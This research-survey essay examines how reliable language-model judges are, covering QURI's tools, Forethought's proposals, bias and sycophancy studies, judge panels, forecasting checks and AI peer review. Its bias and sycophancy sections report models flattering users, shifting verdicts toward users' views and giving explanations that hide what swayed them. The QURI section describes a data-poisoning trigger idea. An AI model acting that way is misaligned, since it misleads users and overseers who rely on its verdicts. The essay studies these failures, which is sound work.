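# Can language models reliably judge arguments, research and forecasts?

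## The case for language models as judges, and what reliability means

A language-model judge is a language model asked to score, rank or check work such as an argument, a research paper, a forecast or another model's answer. AI developers use these judges to compare and train their systems, and writers use them to check drafts for mistakes. Some researchers expect much more. Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that built software for estimation and forecasting, thinks models could become evaluators that people trust as much as the best human experts, at a far lower price. Critics reply that models' verdicts change with factors unrelated to quality, such as the order of two answers or the opinion of the person asking. They add that anyone judged by a model can learn to produce what it rates highly.

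"Reliable" can mean three things in this dispute, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Consistency is how far a judge gives the same verdict when only irrelevant features change. Accuracy is how often the verdict matches ground truth, which is an answer established independently of the judge, such as an election result, a checked proof, or an error that an experimenter planted in a text. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay good once people or models try to get favourable ones. For example, a program that rejected every paper would be perfectly consistent and impossible to game, but useless because it could not tell good papers from bad ones.

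### What a judge does, and what agreement measures

The user gives the model a prompt containing the work and some instructions, the model writes a reply, and a person or program extracts the verdict. In a pairwise choice, the prompt contains two answers and the model picks the better one. This ranks the answers but doesn't show whether either is good. With a numeric score, the model rates one piece of work on a scale, say from 0 to 10. Scores can be compared across works that never shared a prompt, provided that a 7 means the same thing each time. A rubric splits quality into criteria with fixed weights. The model scores each criterion, and the overall score is calculated from those scores and weights.

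People usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. The raw rate of agreement flatters the judge whenever one verdict is much more common than the other, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which takes out the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an editor and a model each accept 30% of papers and agree on 80% of them. If they decided independently, both would accept 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of papers and both would reject 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A program that rejects every paper would agree with this editor 70% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

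Two raters can have a kappa of 1 and both be wrong. If the editor is right on 75% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the model agrees with the editor on 80% of them, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. It is 55% if every disagreement falls on a question the editor got right, and 95% if every disagreement falls on one the editor got wrong. Agreement with people is therefore a useful measure where people judge well, but a weak one where they judge poorly and a better judge would help most.

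### Gooen's argument

Gooen began making his case in 2024 with the claim that language models are easier to test than human experts. A researcher can freeze a model, run it 500 times on one question, then change one thing in the prompt and run it again. Ten researchers can study the same model at once. Human experts remember the last trial and may dislike having their mistakes published. Gooen concedes that tests on past events are suspect, because the training data may contain the outcome. His premise that models are easy to test seems the hardest to dispute, but it doesn't establish that they judge well.

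Gooen also expects it to be cheap and available on demand, which would allow uses that human panels cannot serve. For example, forecasting platforms avoid questions such as whether people will regard a project as a failure, because nobody can predict how a panel will rule. Gooen suggests naming a particular model system in advance and defining the answer as its average verdict over 20 runs. Forecasters could then test how the system rules on imaginary future news, which would make its ruling predictable but not necessarily good.

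In *Epistemics at Scale*, Ben Goldhaber, a former QURI board member, extends the argument from low cost. He says structured attempts to find the root of a disagreement rarely work, even between two well-meaning people, because they run out of time. Preparing a US Supreme Court case takes about 750 to 2,100 hours of skilled work, according to an estimate he got from Google's Gemini model, and AI agents could put that much work into any dispute. A reader had asked why smarter assistants should lead people to the truth when collective truth-seeking so often fails to end in agreement now. Goldhaber replied that many of these failures come from a shortage of time and attention. That is surely true of some, but while extra work helps with what a judge has overlooked and with random variation between runs, it does not correct a consistent bias.

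Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, points out that the analysts most trusted in his own community work mainly from public information, which a model can also read. He says most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy and probably weren't chosen for their skill at it. The most popular public thinkers are arguably better at marketing than at research. If all this is right, even a mediocre model could improve on the human baseline.

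The last premise addresses the worry that models have become good mainly at tasks like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Gooen replies that models have also improved at parts of coding that are hard to check, such as clarity and documentation, and that indirect checks exist for strategy and argument. His strong checks are having the model predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberation, having it play strategy-heavy games such as Civilization 5, and scoring its forecasts. The lighter checks include looking for contradictions and factual errors, comparing the outputs of larger and smaller models, and requiring a detailed justification for any surprising claim.

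These checks are sensible, but they measure different things. Predicting experts' judgments tests agreement. Forecasting tests accuracy, but only on questions that eventually resolve. Searching for contradictions tests consistency, and a model could be consistent while being wrong throughout. None of these checks tests robustness.

Sanjay, a commenter on the essay, accepted that a future model might answer questions such as which companies should fire their chief executives better than the people who handle them now, but doubted that people would trust its answers enough to use them without a way to test it. Gooen agreed that testing is difficult, but replied that people should arguably be just as suspicious of most humans, and predicted that most prominent humans would refuse to take the tests. He would expect decent systems to forecast about as well as people on the forecasting site Metaculus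 who spend ten hours on each question, to have few logical inconsistencies and very low rates of invented facts, and to undergo extensive bias tests and deliberate attacks by other top AI systems, which would bear on robustness. His complaint about double standards is fair, but a board deciding whether to fire its chief executive still couldn't tell whether the model's verdict was good.

The same problem came up in the LessWrong comments on *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, where one reader wanted a way to validate a model's strategic advice. Gooen proposed recording the advice now, having the most trusted AI evaluator ten years from now score it, and asking forecasters today to predict that score. This turns an uncheckable question into a forecast, but it measures agreement with a later judge, whose accuracy would still have to be shown. Another commenter objected to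 the goal itself, fearing that strategic ability might be the last step before AI powerful enough to take over the world, and preferred more passive systems that only validate knowledge. Gooen expected gradual gains and thought such systems would need little agency or power.

### QURI's own trials

In December 2025 QURI released RoastMyPost, a tool that put part of this into practice. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) describes it as experimental. The tool runs a set of mostly narrow checks on a blog post or research document, and for most of them it splits the text into chunks and examines each one separately. The fact check looks up a claim through the search service Perplexity and then judges it. The fallacy check uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a list of common reasoning errors. A conventional maths program checks the arithmetic, with the language model as a fallback. The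 link check only establishes that a website exists, not that it supports the claim.

Gooen called the rate of false positives significant but gave no figure. He said the tool was suited to flagging possible problems for a person to review, but was not reliable enough for anyone to treat its output as publicly authoritative. The fact check could "quickly get expensive", so QURI limited how often it ran on each post.

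Aidan Kankyoku, who tried the tool on an article about animal advocacy, found that most of its flags were based on misunderstandings. The fallacy check marked a sentence in the introduction as an unsupported generalisation, although most of the article went on to support it. The fact check said there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps. Gooen thought it had probably confused the number killed with the number alive. Kankyoku's broader complaint was that a checker gives the author nothing to act on, however high its overall accuracy score, if it confirms most true statements, calls some true statements false and finds hardly any real errors.

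Each check sees only one passage and not the rest of the article, but that cannot fully explain the errors. Anthony DiGiovanni tried two broader reviewers on drafts of philosophical posts, and one of them, the "EA Epistemic Auditor", reads the entire text. The reviews still listed "hidden assumptions" that the posts had explicitly addressed. They also criticised a claim for lacking empirical support when the claim was that something else lacked empirical support. DiGiovanni did find the reviews somewhat useful as a guide to how readers might misread a draft, and David Reinstein reported that the tool helped with both posts and evaluations of research. These reports give a good idea of how a judge goes wrong, but they come from a handful of users and a model from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often a current judge does.

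QURI had already used a language model to decide a small contest. Its *$300 Fermi Model Competition*, in February 2025, offered a prize for an interesting Fermi estimate, which is a rough calculation that reaches a quantity through a chain of approximate factors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each entry three times, from 0 to 10 on four criteria, and QURI averaged the runs. Surprise counted for 40% of the total. Relevance to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, robustness (here meaning sound methods and assumptions) and quality of the Fermi model counted for 20% each.

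The winning entry estimated that climate migration could lead to nearly 300,000 extra patents over 30 years. According to the published *Evaluation Results*, its three runs for surprise came out at 8, 8 and 7, an average of 7.67. With 7.50 for relevance, 7.17 for robustness and 8.80 for quality, the total was

0.4 × 7.67 + 0.2 × 7.50 + 0.2 × 7.17 + 0.2 × 8.80 = 7.76

The runner-up scored 7.60, 0.16 behind the winner. Surprise was averaged over three runs and had a weight of 0.4, so a one-point change in one run would change the total by 0.13. The model had given the winner 8, 8 and 7 for surprise with the same instructions each time, so its scores can vary by a point. If one of the 8s had been a 7, the lead would have shrunk to less than 0.03, and a half-point drop in any single run on another criterion would then have reversed the order.

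More runs can reduce random variation in the scores, but they can't fix other problems. QURI told the model to grade on a curve, with 5 as the median expectation, yet none of the eight entries scored below 6 for quality and the median was close to 8. The entries may have been good, but each prompt covered only one entry, so the model had no others to compare it with. The model's reasons for finding the winner surprising largely repeated what the entrant had presented as counterintuitive, including the value of $4,582 per migrant. Under the rubric, only the model judged surprise, so the contest didn't test those scores against what the relevant communities found surprising. The winner had also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to develop the entry. A judge may favour work produced with its own model, though one contest can't show whether this one did.

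The worst mistake in the contest was a calculation error in the scoring application, not one of Claude's judgments. It led QURI to announce the wrong winner at first, until a participant looked into the application and found the error. This supports Gooen's case, since outsiders can rarely audit a human jury that way. QURI had also reserved the right to deduct up to 100% of the score from entries written to please the model instead of readers, but saw no need to deduct anything. Writing to please the model is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people aim at it. One entrant used the contest to estimate that it would cost between $1,000 and $100,000 to rig a future one by planting text in a new model's training data so that the model would favour entries containing a chosen phrase.

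QURI went into maintenance mode in June 2026, after about seven years. RoastMyPost still runs, but QURI has stopped new research and software development. Gooen said he had felt constrained by compute budgets, had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon, and had accepted an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He did not cite any disappointment with model judges. The compute constraint is slightly at odds with the premise that such judgement is cheap, because thorough checking takes a great many verdicts, even though each one is cheap.

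### What Forethought proposes

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden shares Gooen's view that controlling what a model has seen allows reproducible experiments on judgement, but he pays more attention to what could go wrong. He wants independent evaluators to publish how many of an AI's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether it contradicts itself before different audiences. He also suggests testing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking to the AI about related topics. This seems the most attractive of his tests because it measures the change in people's accuracy, regardless of whether they liked the conversation. Finnveden also cautions that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

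Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut give a more detailed proposal in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025). Their reliability tracker would collect a public figure's past statements and sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises. A model would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened and the promises against what the person did, and rate each type separately. Of the proposals, this one has the firmest ground truth, at least for clear statements. For vague statements, they suggest a weighted average over the plausible readings. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to trust, which would in effect let each user decide what counts as correct. They expect lawsuits. They also expect people to game the ratings by saying only dull things or deleting old errors, and would track both tactics.

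Rhetoric highlighting would mark misleading sentences as people read or write. The software would break a text into explicit and implied claims, fetch the passages it cites, run classifiers for problems such as selective quotation or loaded language, and show only the flags that seem severe and clear enough to be useful. Forethought estimates that making five model calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, would use 3 million tokens for an hour's reading and cost at least $1, possibly hundreds of dollars. RoastMyPost's fallacy check is a cruder version of this proposal, and Kankyoku's experience with it suggests that false alarms may be a bigger obstacle than price. Fetching the cited passages would help with some false alarms, but not with those that occur when a model has the whole text and still misreads the argument.

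Their "epistemic virtue evals" test the AI systems themselves. A flip test swaps only the company or ideology attached to a position and checks whether the verdict changes. A similar test swaps the user's apparent opinion to detect sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. Both tests measure consistency. To measure accuracy, the evals would score a model's stated probabilities against outcomes, and a "pedantic mode" would extract every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and compare each with sources. They propose varying the methods from time to time so that developers cannot simply train for the test.

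Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* acknowledges that this approach is limited by the supply of ground truth. It argues that forecasting is fairly safe, because outcomes become known and tools can build a track record, and that the risk is greatest in conceptual research. People are poor at telling, in the moment, whether an argument has clarified something or merely satisfied them, so training on what they find helpful could produce persuasive tools that steer them away from the truth without anyone noticing. Using AI to judge these tools doesn't solve the problem, since small errors in the early judges may grow as later systems build on them. The essay also warns that a mediocre tool could win people's trust early and keep it by recommending itself, and proposes keeping such tools open to outside audit.

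Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* adds that people who hand their thinking to AI may lose the ability to check it, and that companies or governments could deliberately bias the tools. Even so, it holds that AI could make it much easier to find out what is true. One reader objected that this had barely begun outside fields like mathematics and coding. The reader said it was still impossible to give a model a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy answer about whether its conclusions were reasonable.

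## Verdicts that change when quality does not: bias and sycophancy

Researchers can test a judge's consistency without knowing the right verdict. Much of this work builds on a 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, which reported that models judging chat assistants favoured answers that appeared in a particular position, were longer or came from the judge itself. Position bias has since almost vanished from the leading models, and some of them now favour shorter answers.

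### Position

Researchers measure position bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders and counting how often its verdict changes. Some changes are due to chance, since a model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after a swap. If a swap changes 9% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the excess is 5 percentage points.

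On 439 pairs of answers, the excess was 37 points for one of the two judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and 21 for the other. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was at most 6.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias even in somewhat older models, including GPT-4o. But that test gave the judge two identical answers and allowed it to call a tie. A model can recognise identical answers and still favour an answer because of its position when two different answers are close in quality, which probably explains why GPT-4o passed this test and not the other.

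Position bias also appears in typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these and found the bias in all of them, with an excess of up to 24 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. A typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much, so typed decision models are the natural choice for the mass checking that Gooen has in mind. A simple remedy is to ask in both orders and average the two probabilities, which cancels any preference for a position but doubles the cost. If a judge gives only a verdict, the user can count it as a tie when the verdict changes with the order.

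### Verbosity

To test for verbosity bias, the experimenter pads an answer with redundant sentences without changing its content. Soumik's April 2026 test used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A similar test compared plain text with the same content in markdown, which produces headings and bullet points.

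| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter answers, but when the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, it and the other four judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

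These models are now a year or more old. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five 2026 judges they tested marked padded answers down, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured them. The benchmark they started from padded only the worse answer, so a judge that disliked padding appeared to judge well. When they padded the better answer instead, all five switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased.

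It's debatable whether that is a bias. Both answers in each pair were correct and complete, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, qualities that padding reduces. The same doubt applies to the rewrites in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, which swayed the 2026 judges as much as they swayed older judges. Across the padding and tone tests, the 2026 judges chose the originally better answer 77–84% of the time, down from 94–98% before the rewrites. Some of that drop may be sound judgement, but only human ratings of the rewritten answers could show how much.

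The prompt in these tests already told the judge to ignore length, so that instruction isn't enough. Some leaderboards estimate how length affects a judge's choices and subtract the effect. They need a separate estimate for each judge, because the direction of the effect differs between models. Soumik also tried a prompt that combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning, and ran it in both orders. Agreement with human raters rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. Better agreement doesn't show that the preference about length went away.

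### Self-preference

A model that prefers its own answer may be right, since a strong model's answers are often better and a fair judge would choose them too. Counting how often models vote for themselves therefore mixes up bias and skill. To measure bias, researchers have to hold answer quality constant.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. When it compared two answers by other models, it chose a given one both times in 43% of pairs,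 so its self-preference, the difference between the two rates, was 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer both times in only 19% of pairs, compared with 42% for a given answer when both were by other models. Overall, eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

Subtracting the baseline corrects for position bias but not for the judge's taste. Every pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes in them would therefore still appear to favour itself. Two other language models decided which answers counted as "equally good", although human experts who sorted deliberately hard cases agreed with about 80% of those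 classifications. The researchers cut the bias by 31.5% on average by making the judge choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and taking the majority.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) removed writing style from the test. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, and did so 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without any information about the source. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, giving two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings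 on every criterion. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

The judges next scored selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, while the true source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges scored selections labelled as their own higher and the rest lower. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. For research proposals, scored on a ten-point scale, the "own" label also raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

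Hiding which model wrote a text may reduce bias less for prose than for lists of story elements, because a model's style can reveal the source. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can read images score their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions and that some related models favoured each other's. Combining several judges reduced the effect.

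Telling judges to ignore names may help where hiding the names is impractical. Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction in their prompt and attributed the worse answer to a famous recent model and the better one to an old, weak model. None of the 2026 judges showed a bias.

Reading a judge's explanation is a poor safeguard against bias, because the explanation can omit what swayed the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested older judges by labelling one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapping the labels. The swap shifted GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the date. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date 46% of the time, and its choices still shifted by 37 points.

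### Sycophancy and blind grading

Sycophancy differs from the other biases because its cause lies outside the work. The judge can see what the person asking believes or wants to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that AI assistants gave more favourable feedback on the same text when the user professed to like it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. (Training on people's approval is one likely cause.)

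*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) simulated students asking five OpenAI models for help. The models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by up to the same amount when the student mentioned the right one. The effect was larger in small models, reaching 30% in GPT-4.1 nano compared with 8% in GPT-4o.

The rise shows that going along with the user isn't always a mistake. *BASIL* (2025) argues more generally that a user's opinion can be valid evidence, so a change of verdict may be a rational update. A student who suggests an answer is probably right more often than chance. This defence seems much weaker for a judge of essays or research, because nearly all authors believe their own conclusions, so their belief is almost no evidence that they are right.

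Models' verdicts also depend on how a counterargument is presented. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user sent it as a follow-up message than when the models had to compare both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive even if its conclusion was wrong, and a casual objection swayed models more than a formal critique.

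Models side with users more often as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 13 models discussed contested topics with simulated users who held a fixed view. The share of verdicts that matched the user's view rose from 22% to 71% under direct questioning, and from 41% to 78% under indirect questioning. Some of these changes may be responses to good arguments rather than deference, and the figures don't distinguish the two.

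*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares a model's stance on the same post under two prompts. In the first, the model judges the post, for example one from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, as the work of an unspecified person. In the second, it receives the post as a message from the user. The paper counts any difference in stance as sycophancy and finds that emotional context makes the difference larger. However, the second prompt contains no instruction to evaluate the post, and a model may offer comfort for that reason alone.

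These findings suggest an easy fix, which is to start a new conversation, present the work as a stranger's and leave out what anyone hopes to hear. Decent evidence supports it. Models resist a counterargument better in a side-by-side comparison, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-person opinions swayed models more than third-person ones, whatever expertise the user claimed. A strict grading prompt may also protect judges somewhat when an opinion is visible. When Lukassen and colleagues told their judges that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer, none of the five 2026 judges showed a clear bias, although five of the eight typed decision models did.

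Blind grading therefore works well against sycophancy and bias from labels. It doesn't correct for formatting, padding or tone, or stop a model from favouring prose that resembles its own. It also can't hide which conclusion the author favours when the essay argues for it. Authors are the people most likely to ask for a review, and they have to remember to conceal that the work is theirs every time and resist arguing with the result.

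### Averaging over many judges

One way to deal with error in individual verdicts is to collect many of them. In December 2025 Gooen proposed "opinion fuzzing", putting a question to several models, in several phrasings and through several simulated personas, to study how the answers vary, which a single call can't show. His example asks whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Five models, 20 phrasings and four personas (an energy analyst and a climate investor, for instance) make 400 calls, which he priced at between $0.11 and $3.80 depending on the model. In his invented results, the median probability is 62%, the range runs from 35% to 85%, and asking whether the target is "achievable" raises the estimates by about 12 points.

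Gooen notes that in late 2024, 76% of surveyed prize winners in a forecasting contest for AI systems ran a model repeatedly and took the mean or median of the results. But he names correlated errors as a limitation, because models share training data and methods.

Suppose that n judges are equally noisy, that each has an error variance of σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average is

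ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding judges shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by n. With σ² = 1 and independent errors, twenty judges would cut the variance from 1 to 0.05. With ρ = 0.5, they would cut it only to 0.525, and adding more judges could never bring it below 0.5. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is about 1.9 here. Even that number overstates the benefit of adding judges, because the variance leaves out any bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for markdown.

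A correlation of 0.5 between judges' errors is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, so the three are equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding more independent judges is of limited use if they are often wrong. Ten judges made from five small open models had an error correlation of about 0.2, but were right only 63% of the time on average. Adding five small-model judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than that of the three leading models alone.

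Larger panels do little better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found a correlation of 0.39 and about 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they still differed from the majority of 100 human annotators 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on this dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found about two effective votes among 32 judges on the same kind of task.

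Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online shopping data. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt for the same model added little compared with a model from another developer. If that holds generally, most of opinion fuzzing's gain in accuracy would come from varying the models. Varying the phrasing is still worth a few cents, because it lets the user see when a verdict depends on the wording.

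Choosing the panel carefully also helps a little. Li and colleagues started with the most accurate judges in their pool and replaced one or two with judges that were individually weaker but made different mistakes. The panel's agreement with human annotators rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding such a panel requires cases with trusted answers, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of them to find out which mistakes the judges share.

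## How well verdicts match truth and expert judgement

A model that ignores order, length and flattery can still judge wrongly. To measure how often it does, researchers need an answer they trust more than the model's, which is easier to get for some tasks than others. They can eventually check forecasts against outcomes, and a paper with a planted error has at least one flaw that the experimenter knows about. But for the promise of a research idea or the strength of an argument, they have little to compare the model's verdict with except people's opinions.

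### Forecasts

A language model can make a forecast, resolve a forecasting question (decide afterwards what happened), or judge a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The last is the hardest to check and the closest to what Gooen wants from an evaluator.

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

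In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them several months later. Their resolutions were correct about 95% of the time. Forecasting agents built on Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

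That seems good enough for most purposes, though the remaining errors are large compared with the differences between good forecasters. If 5% of resolutions were wrong at random, a forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 0.05 instead of 0, while Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.015. Random errors affect every forecaster, so the ranking should stay mostly the same on a large set of questions. Shared errors would be worse. If the resolver and a forecaster both trusted the same inaccurate news report, for example, the forecaster would get credit for a wrong answer.

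Bosse and colleagues waited for the outcomes, but many researchers save time by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events as if they were still in the future. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which the answers leak. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on questions that have already been resolved can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Resolution dates gave away the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Search engines also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. Comparisons with human forecasters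 can also be circular, since the model may have found the crowd's forecast and copied it.

None of this helps with a question that resolves in 2040. One option is to look for contradictions. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell the model a $1 bet on each candidate for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this guaranteed profit into a measure of inconsistency. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the measure is

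violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

It is zero when p and q add up to 1. If nobody else can win the election, the two 60% forecasts give 0.041, about four times the level at which the model fails the check.

The researchers ran ten kinds of consistency check on forecasters built from 2024 language models. Forecasters with fewer violations generally had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.85 for one overall measure on questions from prediction platforms and 0.49 for another on questions made from news articles. Some checks on conditional probabilities had correlations above 0.9, while others gave little signal. The checks might differ because a forecaster can pass some of them by answering 50% to everything. Those answers pass the check on opposites but fail one on conditional probabilities, since if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both should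 be 25%.

These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show whether any particular forecast is good. The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks they had optimised for, but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. So contradictions are a useful warning sign, but removing them doesn't add knowledge about the world.

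### Public claims

Resolving a forecasting question is the easiest kind of fact-checking, because the question's writer has already set the date and criteria. Ordinary claims are vaguer. Most claims in a careful article are also true, so false alarms are a serious problem even for an accurate checker. Suppose a collection of articles contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and a checker correctly judges 95% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones. It would flag about 48 of the 50 false claims and about 48 of the 950 true ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong. Kankyoku made a similar complaint about RoastMyPost.

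Since July 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that draft notes for Community Notes, which the social network X uses to attach corrections and context to posts. Human volunteers still rate the notes. The scoring software estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's tendency to rate notes generously, how much from a match between the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and how much from the note itself. X publishes a note only if the part from the note itself is high enough. In practice, people who usually disagree with each other must both find it helpful.

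This arrangement needs the model to research and write well, not to judge reliably. It also measures agreement across viewpoints rather than accuracy, though this protects against partisan notes better than a simple majority would. Haiwen Li and colleagues, who set out the approach in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), acknowledged that polished but misleading notes could win approval if what raters find helpful differs from what is true. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact objected in 2025 that a flood of drafts would add to the load on human reviewers, and feared that AI might end up doing the reviewing as well. The objection has force because volunteers have limited attention, and drafts that are easy to produce take up more of it.

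### Peer review

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI reviewing, at AAAI-26, an AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one AI review, labelled as such, alongside its human reviews, and each AI review cost less than $1. The system examined a paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance) and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores and made no recommendation on acceptance.

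To test the system, the researchers had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on correctness, at 76%, and worst on significance, at 45%. The benchmark did not count false alarms, so it measures only part of the system's accuracy.

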